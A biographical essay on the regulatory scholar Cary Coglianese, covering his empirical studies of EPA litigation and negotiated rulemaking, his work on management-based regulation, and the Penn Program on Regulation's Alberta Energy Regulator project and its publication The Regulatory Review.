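# Cary Coglianese: his career from Michigan to the Penn Program on Regulation, and his turn to AI

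## Who is Cary Coglianese, and what did he learn at Michigan?

Cary Coglianese is an American scholar of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania. He studies how government agencies make rules and whether those rules work as intended. Since about 2016, he has also written on how agencies could use machine learning (software that finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or decide) and how governments should regulate it. By then he had worked on environmental and safety regulation for more than twenty years, first at Harvard and then at Penn, where he founded the Penn Program on Regulation, a research and teaching centre, and its daily publication, The Regulatory Review.

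| Years | Place | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | College of Idaho | Bachelor's degree in philosophy and political science |
| 1991 | University of Michigan | Law degree (JD) and master's degree in public policy |
| 1994 | University of Michigan | PhD in political science |
| 1994–2006 | Harvard University, Kennedy School of Government | Assistant professor of public policy; associate professor from 1998 |
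| Since 2006 | University of Pennsylvania | Professor of law and of political science; director of the Penn Program on Regulation |

The National Academy of Public Administration's profile page, *Cary Coglianese*, gives the same dates for his academic posts. He has been a fellow of the academy since 2023.

### An EPA rule, from proposal to lawsuit

Most of his early work concerns the procedure by which government agencies make binding rules. Legislatures give agencies the power to make and enforce these rules, often to fill in details that a statute leaves open. For example, Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1963 and has amended it heavily since, but the Act doesn't specify every detail of how a steel mill should measure the pollution that drifts over its fence. Congress left such details to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

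The EPA uses rulemaking to make mills monitor the air at the fence line. It publishes a proposed rule, and anyone may comment, including steel companies, environmental groups and neighbors. The staff read the comments, revise the draft or explain why they haven't, and publish a final version that binds the mills. The EPA may skip the comment stage only for what the law calls "good cause". It relied on that exception when it postponed the mills' monitoring deadline to April 2027 or later, reasoning that several deadlines were close and the mills could not meet them. Five environmental groups then went to court, according to the judges' opinion on FindLaw.

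Going to court here means filing a petition for review, which asks judges to set the rule aside or send it back to the agency. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Phillips, Buente and colleagues, 2009), which asked the Supreme Court to hear a Clean Air Act case, gives the deadline as 60 days, after which the courts have no power to hear the challenge. The judges decide whether the rule is contrary to law and whether it is "arbitrary or capricious", which means roughly that the agency failed to reason its way from the evidence to the rule. They do not consider whether they would have written the same rule. Challengers often lose on both counts. When the Environmental Defense Fund and other groups challenged a recent EPA rule on the changes a plant may make without an air permit, the court found neither fault and denied their petitions (opinion on FindLaw).

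Administrative law governs what an agency may do, what steps it must take, and how courts review its actions.

### Three degrees and one question

Law school trains a student to ask the questions those judges ask, such as whether the Clean Air Act authorises fence-line monitoring and whether the EPA had good cause to skip the comments. Coglianese finished Michigan's law school magna cum laude in 1991 and joined the Order of the Coif, an honour society for leading law graduates. He also took a master's degree in public policy that year. That degree prepares people to advise on choices, so they learn to ask what problem the monitoring addresses, what else might address it, and what each option would cost. His doctorate in political science added the slowest of the three skills, gathering evidence on how officials and organised groups behave and testing explanations against it.

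Coglianese gave his fullest explanation of why a lawyer would want that last skill in *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law* (2002). He argued that administrative law rests on assumptions about how procedures change what officials do. Lawmakers open rulemaking to public comment partly because they believe openness keeps an industry from capturing its regulator. They make agencies estimate costs and benefits because they believe this leads to better rules. These are claims about cause and effect, and nobody can settle them by reading statutes. An agency can follow a procedure fully, satisfy the courts, and still write the same rule it would have written without the procedure.

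To know what a procedure does, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which no one can observe. Laboratory scientists deal with this problem by changing one thing at a time, and medical researchers by assigning treatments at random. Agencies can seldom do the same, because the law expects them to treat like cases alike. Researchers are left to compare outcomes before and after a reform, or between places that have the procedure and places that don't.

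Both kinds of comparison can mislead. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to carry out an economic analysis of every major rule. If rules became cheaper after that, the order might be the reason, but so might Reagan's appointees, who took over the agencies at about the same time with different ideas about regulation. Coglianese suggested comparing American states that require such analysis with states that do not, while controlling for which party holds power. He also warned of selection bias. An agency that can choose which rules to analyse could well pick the ones it already expects to look good, and people would then credit the analysis with results that came from the choice of rules.

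The evidence he gathered on Reagan's requirement was discouraging. In a sample of nearly fifty major rulemakings, agencies had quantified the costs and benefits of the different options only about a quarter of the time, and statistical studies had failed to find that the requirement made rules more cost-effective. Characteristically, he did not conclude that it was useless. The requirement might have prevented worse rules even if wasteful ones continued, and in 2002 no one had a good comparison with which to find out.

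### Counting the lawsuits

His doctoral research had already applied this way of thinking to the petition for review. The National Science Foundation (1992) supported it with a grant of $8,585 from September 1992 to August 1994, and Michigan added a Gerald R. Ford Fellowship. He originally planned to study how interest groups decide which claims to take to court. Scholars had models of how individuals make that decision but understood much less about organisations. Coglianese proposed to interview the staff and lawyers of 25 groups active in environmental policy and to read their court briefs. Environmental statutes differ in who has standing (the right to bring a suit), what a challenger must prove and who pays the lawyers, and he also planned to examine whether these differences affect a group's choice of cases.

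Coglianese's (1994) thesis, *Challenging the Rules*, was broader. The fullest short account of it comes from the American Political Science Association (APSA), which gave it the 1995 Edward S. Corwin Award for the best dissertation in public law. Coglianese built a data set of EPA rules and the suits that groups filed against them, and recorded which groups took part at each stage, from the drafting of a rule to the bargaining that followed a court's decision. He also interviewed people in the groups and in government to explain what he found. The award committee credited him with the first systematic study of the cases groups *file*, as opposed to those that courts decide. Most of the suits settled before any judge became involved, so a scholar who read only the judgments would have missed most of the litigation.

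Coglianese found that groups challenged about 25 per cent of all EPA rules in court, and about 35 per cent of the most significant ones. At the time, people who wrote about the EPA commonly believed the share was 80 per cent. That figure went back to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and journalists, officials and academics had repeated it for years. They often cited it alongside an output of three hundred rules a year, which would mean 240 contested rules. At the rate Coglianese found, there would be about 75. When judges ruled on the challenges, they usually upheld the EPA.

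The fear of a lawsuit may have influenced officials long before anyone filed one, and the count of lawsuits cannot rule that out. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulation in a Litigious State* (2026), the scholar Robert Kagan argues that the threat of litigation makes American officials keep closer to the wording of their statutes, which can make them rigid but can also keep them attentive to what the statutes are for. Coglianese's later work suggests a similar effect. In 2020 he and Daniel Walters published a study of fifty years of litigation over EPA rules. According to Penn Law, they suggest that the agency's professional staff adapt to the legal climate to manage the risk of suits. If so, a low rate of lawsuits is partly the result of caution inside the agency, and the rate alone doesn't show what is lost through that caution.

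James Spriggs of Washington University, whose dissertation shared the Corwin Award with Coglianese's, studied what agencies did after the Supreme Court or the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled against them. According to APSA, he found that Supreme Court decisions brought about significant policy change in 67 per cent of the cases. The two findings are compatible, since courts seldom overturn a rule, but when the Supreme Court does, the agency usually has to change course. Coglianese's numbers do contradict the claim that EPA rules are normally challenged in court. Reformers had used that claim as one argument for negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency seeks agreement among the affected groups before it proposes a rule.

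### Why sue someone you have to keep working with?

The count did not explain the suits that groups did bring. Scholars of disputes had long held that people sue when their relationship is distant, brief or already over. Neighbours who expect to remain neighbours, for example, talk instead. On that view, the organisations that dealt with the EPA most often should have been the least likely to sue it.

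Coglianese's article *Litigating within Relationships* (1996), published in the Law & Society Review, reports that the groups with the most sustained relationships with the EPA were also the most likely to take it to court. Industry groups brought most of the suits. This also counts against a second theory, that groups go to court when they are too weak to win in ordinary politics, because the groups that sued most also took part most in making the rules.

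His explanation depends on what he called disturbance, or how much disruption it causes to move from one way of handling a dispute to another. If two shopkeepers have always settled their differences over coffee and one sues the other, almost everything about their dealings changes, and the friendship may not survive. A trade association and the EPA have no such informal relationship to lose. They have been arguing about the meaning of a statute since the first draft of the rule, quite possibly through lawyers, and a petition for review continues that argument in court, so neither side has to see it as a betrayal.

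A suit can even be useful to both sides, and APSA lists three advantages that Coglianese identified. Litigation can give the parties a way out of a strict deadline set by Congress. It also reduces the number of people involved, because anyone may comment on a proposed rule but only the parties negotiate a settlement. Finally, the parties can negotiate in secret. Bargaining continued even after the EPA lost in court. Judicial review was serving as another place for agencies and interest groups to make deals, though lawyers had tended to think of it as a check on those deals.

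Disturbance explains well why a lawsuit does so little harm to these relationships, but it explains less clearly why frequent participants sue more. A large trade association has more money than most groups and more at stake in each rule, so one would expect it both to comment on rules and to sue over them, even if suing did some damage. The two explanations are compatible. The evidence comes from a single agency whose work is unusually legal from the start, and the theory itself implies that a lawsuit should hurt more where officials and firms deal with each other more informally.

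Kim Lane Scheppele supervised the thesis, and she had won the same prize ten years earlier for a dissertation on legal secrets, as APSA's *Edward S. Corwin Award Recipients* shows.

### His own account of his values

Coglianese has said little in print about what drives his research, but he discussed it in an interview with Brousseau (2018) for *Focus on*, a series for people who work in healthcare regulation. He said he liked to think that he valued an open mind, and connected this with his interest in basing regulatory decisions on evidence, or "letting the chips fall where they may", and with his willingness to learn from people with differing views on policy. He had shown the same openness earlier in the interview, when asked whether aligning American and European drug rules improves regulation. He replied that harmonising bad rules only makes them compatible, and that each case needs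 its own analysis.

Some readers had detected the influence of philosophical pragmatism, the American tradition that judges ideas by their practical effects. Coglianese, whose first degree was partly in philosophy, told Brousseau he was "not necessarily averse to that connection". He gave this cautious acceptance twenty-four years after his doctorate, so it is weak evidence of what he believed as a student. But pragmatism does describe the dissertation well. He took a widely repeated claim, worked out what would be true if it were correct, and checked those predictions against the evidence.

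This kind of pragmatism still needs a standard for what counts as an improvement. Coglianese's was that regulation should raise people's well-being and ensure that everyone is treated with dignity and respect. Well-being is much easier to measure than dignity and respect. A private settlement between the EPA and a trade association may produce a more workable rule at less cost, and a study of outcomes would record that gain. It would be much harder to measure whether the process respected the neighbour who sent in a comment about the steel mill but had no seat at the settlement talks.

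## What did he work out at Harvard between 1994 and 2006?

At Harvard's Kennedy School, Coglianese taught environmental policy, policy analysis and research methods, and founded the Regulatory Policy Program, which he chaired from 2000 to 2006. He also held visiting posts in law at Stanford in 2004 and at Vanderbilt and Penn in 2005. His research at Harvard began with negotiated rulemaking, because the count of lawsuits in his dissertation had weakened one of the main arguments for it.

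### A committee before the proposal

In a negotiated rulemaking, the EPA invites people likely to object to a rule to help write the proposal. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency announces its plan to negotiate and lists the interests it expects the rule to affect. People then have 30 days to comment or ask to join the negotiating committee. The committee normally has at most 25 members, including an agency representative, and meets in public. Consensus means unanimous agreement, unless the members unanimously agree to a lower threshold. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency usually publishes the committee's draft as its proposed rule, and the ordinary comment period begins.

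Negotiation therefore adds a stage to rulemaking, and its supporters expected that stage to save at least as much time and effort as it took. In a 1982 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, the lawyer Philip Harter argued that groups that had bargained over a rule would have less to fight about later. The idea won support from both parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*. In 1993 the National Performance Review, the Clinton administration's study of how to improve government, reported that negotiation had saved the EPA up to eighteen months on a rule, and that the share of EPA rules challenged in court had dropped from 80 per cent to 20 per cent for negotiated rules.

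### Twelve rules at the EPA

In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Coglianese tested both claims. He searched the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, and found 67 negotiated rulemakings that federal agencies had announced by the end of 1996. Agencies had abandoned 13, another 19 were still pending, and 35 had produced a final rule. Those 35 made up less than 0.1% of all final rules in the period. They took between 179 days, for a rule on drawbridges over the Chicago River, and 2,528 days, for one on protecting farmworkers from pesticides.

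For a comparison, he used the EPA, which had completed twelve negotiated rules, more than any other agency. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had already measured how long the EPA took to complete its more substantial rules in the late 1980s. Their average was 1,108 days, compared with 778 for the four negotiated rules in their sample, and the National Performance Review had relied on that difference. Coglianese measured the time taken for all twelve negotiated rules. He also repeated the calculation with three unfinished negotiations included, as if the EPA had completed them at the end of 1996.

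| Measure | Negotiated EPA rules | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, 12 finished rules | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Average time, with the 3 unfinished rules | 1,129 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time, 12 finished rules | 777 days | 872 days |
| Median time, with the 3 unfinished rules | 1,104 days | 872 days |
| Rules challenged in court | 6 of 12 (50%) | 35% |

The 35 per cent is his earlier figure for significant rules under two major statutes, the Clean Air Act and the main law on hazardous waste.

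Twelve rules are a small sample. If each had a 35 per cent chance of drawing a lawsuit, six or more would be challenged about one time in five, so the figures give little reason to think that negotiation provokes lawsuits. They are, however, strong evidence against the claim that negotiation nearly eliminates them. The time savings are harder to judge. The twelve finished rules were about three months faster by either average or median, but that advantage disappears when the unfinished rules are included.

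One of the six challenged rules, the EPA's standards for cleaner-burning gasoline, was a supposed model of the method. The agency had negotiated the standards with oil companies, carmakers, environmental groups and renewable fuel producers, and a trade report had called the result nearly litigation-proof. Within ten days of the final rule's publication, the American Petroleum Institute and Texaco had petitioned for review. Two more oil companies sued, as did an association of tank truck operators, which had no seat on the committee and objected that the rule made its members liable for the quality of fuel they only carried. Venezuela and Brazil later persuaded the World Trade Organization that part of the rule discriminated against foreign refiners.

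Coglianese thought negotiation could create conflicts of its own, and he called the procedure "an oversold solution to an overstated problem". An agency has to choose who sits on the committee, and those it leaves out may resent a draft that their competitors helped to write. Members can later disagree about what they agreed to, or about what their silence on a point meant. A company that conceded one clause to win another will also resent it more if the agency then changes the clause it won.

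### Harter's objections

Harter called the findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He was still arguing the point early in George W. Bush's presidency, at a panel discussion transcribed in FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?*. Without naming Coglianese, he allowed that "my colleague from Harvard" might be right if one wanted to count docket entries (the filings in a court's register). Harter reckoned that negotiation made rulemaking a third faster, saving a little over a year. Much of the disagreement is about when a rulemaking begins and ends, and what counts as a lawsuit.

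Coglianese measured from the date an agency announced that it intended to negotiate. Kerwin and Furlong had measured from the date a rule entered the EPA's internal management system, which was usually earlier. For the four rules measured both ways, Coglianese's method gave times about four months shorter on average, which made negotiation look faster than it was. Adding the same four months to all twelve negotiated rules would raise their average to roughly 1,144 days, slightly above the comparison group's.

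Harter objected to the end date Coglianese used to measure how long a rule took. He said the EPA published the gasoline standard six months after the committee finished, because refiners needed years of notice to rebuild their plants. The final rule could then wait, and Coglianese had counted that wait as delay. The complaint is fair for the gasoline rule, but conventional rules also sit idle, and using an earlier end date only for negotiated rules would bias the comparison in their favor.

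They had a similar dispute over a rule on leaks from chemical equipment. The EPA folded the committee's agreement into a much larger rule after Congress amended the Clean Air Act, and the whole process took 1,823 days. Coglianese also tried counting only the days up to the committee's last announced meeting, in 1990. The three major air rules that the EPA had negotiated still averaged 763 days, compared with 648 for the major air rules in Kerwin and Furlong's study.

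The farmworker rule affects the average more than any other rule does. One party had left those negotiations, which never reached full consensus. Leaving the rule out lowers the average from 1,013 days to about 876 for the other eleven. A study of what successful negotiations achieve could reasonably exclude it, but an agency deciding whether to negotiate should include it, because the agency cannot know in advance which talks will collapse.

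Harter pointed out that the Clean Air Act gives challengers very little time to sue, so a group may file to protect its position while it settles details with the agency. He said no court had ever conducted a substantive review of a rule that matched what the committee had agreed. Coglianese had counted every petition, but he had done the same for conventional rules, and groups file protective petitions against those too. Judges decided only 29 per cent of the challenges to EPA rules filed in the federal appeals court in Washington between 1979 and 1990. They decided two of the six challenges to negotiated rules. Counting only judgments would therefore lower the totals for both kinds of rule without making negotiation look much better.

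Harter's point is similar to Coglianese's own earlier finding that a lawsuit often continues a negotiation. If so, the fact that half of the negotiated rules ended up in court is weaker evidence against negotiation than it seems. Coglianese acknowledged in a footnote that a petition does not prove the process failed. But he was judging negotiation by the standard its advocates had chosen, and Congress had passed the 1990 Act largely to keep rules out of court.

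Harter and Coglianese also disagreed about which rules agencies negotiate. Harter said agencies negotiated the hardest rules, which they could not finish any other way. If so, negotiation would count as a success even if its results only equalled those of other rules. Coglianese argued that agencies picked easier cases, since the official criteria favoured rules with few affected parties and a reasonable chance of agreement. The EPA had never negotiated its national air quality standards, and an early agency report described its negotiated rules as "second-tier". About a third of the twelve negotiated rules were major rules, close to the 29 per cent in the comparison group. The two groups therefore look similar in economic importance, but a rule with a small economic effect can still be bitterly contested, and neither man had a good measure of how contested a rule was before the talks began.

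Coglianese replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research. By then Harter was also arguing that speed and lawsuits mattered less because negotiation produced better rules. Coglianese answered that Harter had offered no credible evidence for this.

Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, argued that people who took part in negotiations regarded the process and its results as more legitimate. An earlier draft from the same research programme, which Coglianese cites, had found a smaller contrast: 85 per cent of participants in negotiated rulemakings said the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, compared with 76 per cent in conventional ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a 2003 chapter, *Is Satisfaction Success?*, Coglianese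 argued that participants' satisfaction is poor evidence of a successful policy, since they may be pleased with a rule that does little for the wider public.

Agencies showed little interest in the procedure. At the panel, Jay Lefkowitz, then general counsel of the White House budget office, called formal negotiation "a relatively rare occurrence" and said the EPA had used it much less in recent years.

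### Regulating how a firm plans

Coglianese's two large projects at Harvard were on negotiated rulemaking, which changes how an agency writes a rule, and on what a rule requires firms to do. For the second, he and David Lazer, a political scientist at the Kennedy School, published *Management-Based Regulation* in the Law & Society Review in 2003. They divided a firm's work into three stages: planning, acting, and producing results, some of them harmful. A regulator can step in at any stage.

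Prescriptive regulation applies to the acting stage. It might require every fish-processing plant to install a particular chiller, and an inspector then only has to look for the chiller. Performance-based regulation applies to results. It might cap the amount of a toxin in the fish and let the plant decide how to stay under the cap. Management-based regulation applies to planning. It requires the plant to work out what could go wrong in its own building, decide how to prevent it, and keep checking that the plan works.

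Food safety was one of their main cases. The method there is called hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP, and the food company Pillsbury helped develop it in the 1960s to keep astronauts from getting food poisoning. In the 1990s federal regulators made it compulsory for seafood, meat and poultry. A plant that packs fresh tuna would go through it roughly as follows:

1. The plant looks for hazards. Tuna that gets too warm can form histamine, which makes people ill and which cooking does not destroy.
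2. It finds the points where it can control the hazard, such as the loading dock and the cold store, and sets a limit for each, such as a maximum temperature.
3. Staff monitor the limit, perhaps with a recording thermometer.
4. If the store gets too warm, they hold back the affected fish, test or discard it, and repair the fault.
5. They keep records of the readings and repairs, check that the thermometer itself is accurate, and revise the plan when it proves inadequate.

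The inspector's job also changes, from checking whether the plant is clean that morning to reviewing records that can show what happened on days when no inspector came.

Coglianese and Lazer expected this approach to suit industries where firms differ and results are hard to measure. A regulator can prescribe one good method if firms are much alike, or set a target and leave firms alone if it can measure results cheaply. Food plants often fit neither description. A smokehouse and an oyster packer face different hazards, contamination is usually invisible, and testing destroys the fish, so a plant can't test all of them. The plant also knows its own equipment better than any official does. The approach is also more suitable when a firm has its own reasons to care about the problem, as a food company does when an outbreak could ruin its reputation.

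Coglianese and Lazer took seriously the objection that a firm can write an excellent plan and never follow it, or fill in a whole week of temperature readings on Friday afternoon. A regulator who cannot measure results well enough to set a performance standard will also struggle to tell whether the planning has done any good, and people disagree about what good management is. They concluded that the approach needs more government involvement than it appears to. Regulators have to decide how detailed the plans must be, whether to approve them, whether firms must carry them out, and who checks.

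The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 required manufacturers to study how they could use fewer toxic chemicals, but did not require them to adopt the options they found. *Leveraging the Private Sector* (2006), which Coglianese edited with his Harvard colleague Jennifer Nash, included a study by the economist Lori Snyder Bennear of fourteen such state laws, including this one. She compared plants covered by the laws with plants elsewhere and found that the covered plants had cut their reported toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent more. The effect seemed to fade after about six years, perhaps because the first round of planning had found the cheap improvements.

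This is better evidence than a set of case studies, and it suggests that requiring firms to plan can change what they do even when they are free to ignore the plan. But plants reported their own releases, and a pound of a mild chemical counted the same as a pound of a dangerous one. States that pass such laws may also press their manufacturers in other ways. For food, the early evidence was harder to interpret, because the Department of Agriculture had introduced salmonella limits along with the planning requirement for meat and poultry, and any improvement could have come from either.

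### Would the public comment if it were easier?

Comment periods are open to everyone, but companies and organised groups write most of the comments on most rules. In the early 2000s many officials and scholars hoped that the internet would change this, because citizens would no longer have to find the Federal Register in a library or visit a reading room in Washington. In January 2003 the government opened Regulations.gov, a single website where anyone could look up proposed rules and comment on them.

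Coglianese began working on e-rulemaking, the use of digital technology in making rules, with a National Science Foundation project in 2002 and 2003. The project brought together officials, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists to work out what research the subject needed. By 2006 there was enough experience to test the hope that e-rulemaking would increase public participation. In *Citizen Participation in Rulemaking*, published in the Duke Law Journal, he compared participation before and after agencies went online and found that it had barely changed. A typical proposal still drew few comments from ordinary citizens.

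A few rules did attract huge numbers of comments. The Forest Service received more than a million on its plan to limit road building in national forests, but most were form letters or postcards that advocacy groups had organised, and the agency had proposed the rule before Regulations.gov existed. Mass campaigns have also accounted for much of the new participation since then.

Coglianese argued that the trip to the reading room had never been the main obstacle. Anyone who wants to comment usefully on a limit for a chemical in drinking water has to know that the proposal exists, understand a long technical document, and believe that one more comment will make a difference. A website makes it somewhat easier to find out about the proposal, but it does little to help people understand the document or to persuade them that their comment will matter. Most people would also rather spend their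 time on other things.

He still thought the technology was worth getting right. In November 2004 he, Stuart Shapiro and Steven Balla filed recommendations on behalf of 58 legal scholars and social scientists for the design of the government's new central system for rulemaking files. The American Bar Association's administrative law section endorsed them within a week. Researchers also stood to benefit from such a system, since Coglianese had needed several research assistants to gather the records for his 1997 study. He later wrote a chapter on the subject, titled *Weak Democracy, Strong Information*.

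## What did he build at the University of Pennsylvania?

Coglianese moved to Penn in 2006 as the Edward B. Shils Professor of Law, with a second appointment in political science. That year he founded the Penn Program on Regulation (PPR), on much the same lines as the programme he had chaired at Harvard, and he still directs it. He was also the law school's associate dean for academic affairs in 2008–09 and its deputy dean the following year.

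### Sixty affiliates and a claim to neutrality

The Penn Program on Regulation now has more than 60 affiliated faculty and researchers from eight schools across the university. They work together on particular projects. In 2018, Coglianese told Brousseau that the program drew on more than 30 faculty.

One of PPR's first books, published in 2009, was about the safety of imported goods, a subject that needs several disciplines. If a factory abroad paints toys with lead paint, a toxicologist can estimate the harm, a trade lawyer knows what the importing country may do about it, and an economist can ask whether importers would inspect the factory on their own. Coglianese edited the book with Adam Finkel, an expert on risk, and David Zaring, a legal scholar. Later books were about whether American regulation had broken down and whether regulation destroys jobs.

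PPR also supports the law school's courses on regulation, runs short courses for officials and managers, and brings regulators to campus to meet students and faculty. Its affiliates testify at government hearings and sit on advisory committees.

Coglianese told Brousseau that many think tanks lean to one side, while PPR offers "a neutral space for evidence-based inquiry". He has been willing to check the claims of both parties. In 2020 he, Natasha Sarin and Stuart Shapiro issued *Deregulatory Deceptions*, a PPR report on the Trump administration's claims about its regulatory reforms. A Republican reader could reasonably wonder how neutral that was, but Coglianese had also spent years disputing the Clinton administration's figures on negotiated rulemaking.

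### Alberta asks for a definition of excellence

PPR's best-documented project began in November 2014, when the Alberta Energy Regulator hired it to work out what makes a regulator excellent. Alberta had created the agency the year before to oversee oil, gas, coal and oil sands projects from first application to final cleanup. The Alberta Energy Regulator (2014) said it wanted to identify the attributes of a "best-in-class" regulator, understand how it could adopt them, and find a credible way to measure them. PPR won the $1.2 million project in a competition, and its team was to work independently of the agency, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *$1.2 Million from the Alberta Energy Regulator to Develop Models*.

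In the interim report, *Listening and Learning* (2015), Coglianese compared regulators with the police. Both patrol for violations, but the police deal with conduct the law bans outright, while regulators oversee activities society wants to continue. Alberta wanted both oil and clean water, so it could not judge its regulator only by how many wells the agency shut down. Coglianese divided a regulator's work into choosing priorities, solving problems, managing staff and dealing with the public, and argued that all four matter because of the results they produce.

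The team held its main consultations in the spring of 2015. Scholars and officials met in Philadelphia in March. A week later, members of Aboriginal communities from across Alberta met for a day in Edmonton (Sokoloff, Shapiro and Coglianese, 2015, *Summary Report*). In April about sixty people spent three days in Calgary, among them landowners, oil companies, environmental groups and local officials. By the end of the project PPR had interviewed more than 60 people, held four dialogues with over 150 participants, and commissioned more than 35 papers (The Regulatory Review, *Penn Program on Regulation Issues Final Report of Best–in-Class Regulator Initiative*).

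Coglianese published the final report in October 2015. He reduced excellence to three attributes, each with three parts:

| Attribute | Its parts |
|---|---|
| Utmost integrity | Fidelity to law, respect for democracy, commitment to the public interest |
| Empathic engagement | Even-handedness, listening, responsiveness |
| Stellar competence | Analytical capability, the means to act, high performance |

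Suppose a rancher believes gas from a nearby well is making the family ill. A competent regulator has the staff and instruments to test the air. An engaged one listens to both the rancher and the company, and explains what it finds. One with integrity publishes the results even if they embarrass the company or the regulator itself. Coglianese told Brousseau that regulators most often overlook engagement, because keeping up with the technical side takes so much of their time.

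He also recommended that regulators measure their own performance. Because no single number would be enough, he proposed combining regular indicators with careful studies of whether particular rules had their intended effects. He had asked a similar question about administrative procedures in 2002.

One weakness of the definition is that few people would argue against integrity or competence. It doesn't tell a regulator what to do when a landowner wants a well closed and the company has a valid permit. Stewart (2015), a law scholar who attended the Calgary meeting, raised a similar problem with it in *Reflections on the Alberta Energy Regulator's Best-In-Class Regulatory Initiative*. He respected Coglianese and the scholars Coglianese had recruited, but he called the meeting "a feel good event". The participants shared little technical knowledge, so they talked in generalities, and no one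 tested the real conflicts between them. Staff from the regulator also moved between the rooms as observers, which may have made some people more careful about what they said.

Coglianese had long argued that participants' satisfaction is poor evidence of good policy, so he had reason to be cautious about a friendly meeting. He kept the definition general partly because he wanted one that any regulator could use. The interim report left each agency to define the attributes more specifically and collect its own data.

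The Environmental Law Centre, an Alberta charity, took part in the project and was hopeful about the outcome. Its *Update on the Alberta Energy Regulator's Best-in-Class Initiative* reports that participants in Calgary repeatedly said a regulator can be excellent only within a good system, in which the government sets clear environmental objectives. The Fraser Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, later suggested in *Evaluating Alberta's Energy Regulator* that shorter approval times and less uncertainty for companies be added as explicit aims.

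### What does it mean for a regulator to pay?

The industry pays the Alberta regulator's entire budget, as Nikiforuk (2019) reported in *Alberta's Energy Regulator Blasted for Conflicts, Mismanagement and Misusing Millions*, and the government sets the rates. The money for PPR's study of good regulation therefore came indirectly from oil and gas companies. Stewart wrote that some environmental groups were ready to dismiss such projects as a way to make existing practices look legitimate.

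PPR's project had reasonable protections against a sponsor who wants a flattering answer. The team worked independently, outside experts were to review a draft of the final report, and, according to the interim report, PPR would not give the regulator "a grade or a stamp of approval". Scholars at other universities wrote many of the papers, including one on democratic accountability by Kathryn Harrison of the University of British Columbia.

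They do less to limit a sponsor's power to choose the question. The regulator asked what excellence would look like, and the project's terms excluded an assessment of the regulator's own performance. Such an assessment could have asked who would pay to clean up Alberta's oil and gas sites, which depended partly on the government, since it decides how much companies must put up as security. The regulator had told the public that the cleanup would cost about $60 billion, most of it unfunded. One of its vice-presidents later presented a figure of $260 billion, which the agency described as a worst case. Under the project's terms, the regulator could say that it was working with leading scholars on excellence without having them examine its record.

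The Environmental Law Centre's *Alberta Energy Regulator issues its Model for Regulatory Excellence* reports that the regulator adopted the three attributes in what it called the Alberta Model. The regulator also set up an internal training centre around them. A scandal over integrity followed, according to Ganley's *Crisis of Confidence*. The agency's chief executive, Jim Ellis, had spoken at the Calgary meeting and welcomed Coglianese's final report. In 2019 Alberta's ethics commissioner found that Ellis had helped to create a separate body, the International Centre for Regulatory Excellence, mainly to provide himself with future work or pay. The venture used at least $5.4 million of the regulator's money, and the agency recovered about $3.1 million of it. The Auditor General of Alberta (2019) also found that the board's oversight was ineffective.

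Ellis began planning the venture in 2016, after PPR had finished, and neither Nikiforuk nor Ganley links PPR to it. By Coglianese's definition, the regulator had failed, and it was also failing on engagement. People near the town of Cochrane had complained for years that fracking was polluting their air and harming their health. In 2016 the regulator oversaw a study of gases from the wells, but a local rancher, Howard Hawkwood, told Nikiforuk in October 2019 that residents were still waiting for the results.

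An agency can easily adopt a definition of excellence and then ignore it, much as Coglianese and Lazer had feared firms would do with their safety plans. A whistleblower and three public watchdogs exposed the failure in Alberta.

Alberta was one of many funders. The table lists some of the others, with the Harvard years first.

| Years | Funder | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Ford Foundation | Regulation |
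| 2001 | Smith Richardson Foundation | Judicial review of rulemaking |
| 2001–02 | Federal Railroad Administration | Performance-based regulation |
| 2001–02 | Kansai Keizai Doyukai, a Japanese business association | Performance-based regulation |
| 2002–03 | American Chemistry Council | Conference on environmental policy |
| 2002–04 | EPA | New regulatory strategies; programmes that reward firms for good environmental records |
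| 2010–13 | Robert Wood Johnson Foundation | Enforcement of workplace safety rules |
| 2015 | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | Regulatory indicators |
| 2015–17 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Teaching about technical standards |
| 2015–18 | Kauffman Foundation | Business influence on regulation |

The American Chemistry Council represents chemical manufacturers, who have an obvious interest in flexible environmental rules, and it paid for the conference while Coglianese was studying such rules. The range of funders makes it unlikely that he depended on any one of them. There is also some evidence that he was willing to disappoint a sponsor. The EPA had paid for research on its reward programmes, and its flagship programme, Performance Track, recognised plants that the agency considered environmental leaders. In a long post-mortem on Performance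 Track in 2014, Coglianese and Jennifer Nash concluded that its plants stood out more for their eagerness to engage with government and their communities than for any proven environmental superiority.

### From RegBlog to The Regulatory Review

Coglianese and one research assistant put up the first posts of the Penn Program on Regulation's daily publication on 24 December 2009, under the name RegBlog. One was a short item on President Obama's order for more open government, according to the program's *Celebrating 15 Years of The Regulatory Review*. At the time, Coglianese thought of the blog as a public service. Over the next year or so, he and a student, Jonathan Mincer, recruited a team of editors, and in April 2011 they launched RegBlog publicly as a student-run magazine.

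On 5 April 2017 the publication became The Regulatory Review. Coglianese and Kim Kirschenbaum, the student editor-in-chief, explained there that the old name had never conveyed how much selection and editing went into each essay. By December 2024 it had published more than 4,500 essays and was appearing at least six days a week.

In The Regulatory Review's *Teaching Regulatory Law Through Online Publishing*, Coglianese described how the editing teaches students. They take a yearlong seminar and write a paper of up to 1,000 words every other week on a subject of their choice. A student might have to explain a new rule on bank capital to a busy reader who has never worked in a bank, which is hard to do without understanding the rule. Coglianese grades the papers. A board of third-year students also reads them and picks the best for possible publication, and their writers then revise them with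 an editor who often started out knowing little about the subject. Each board chooses the next year's board through a competitive application process.

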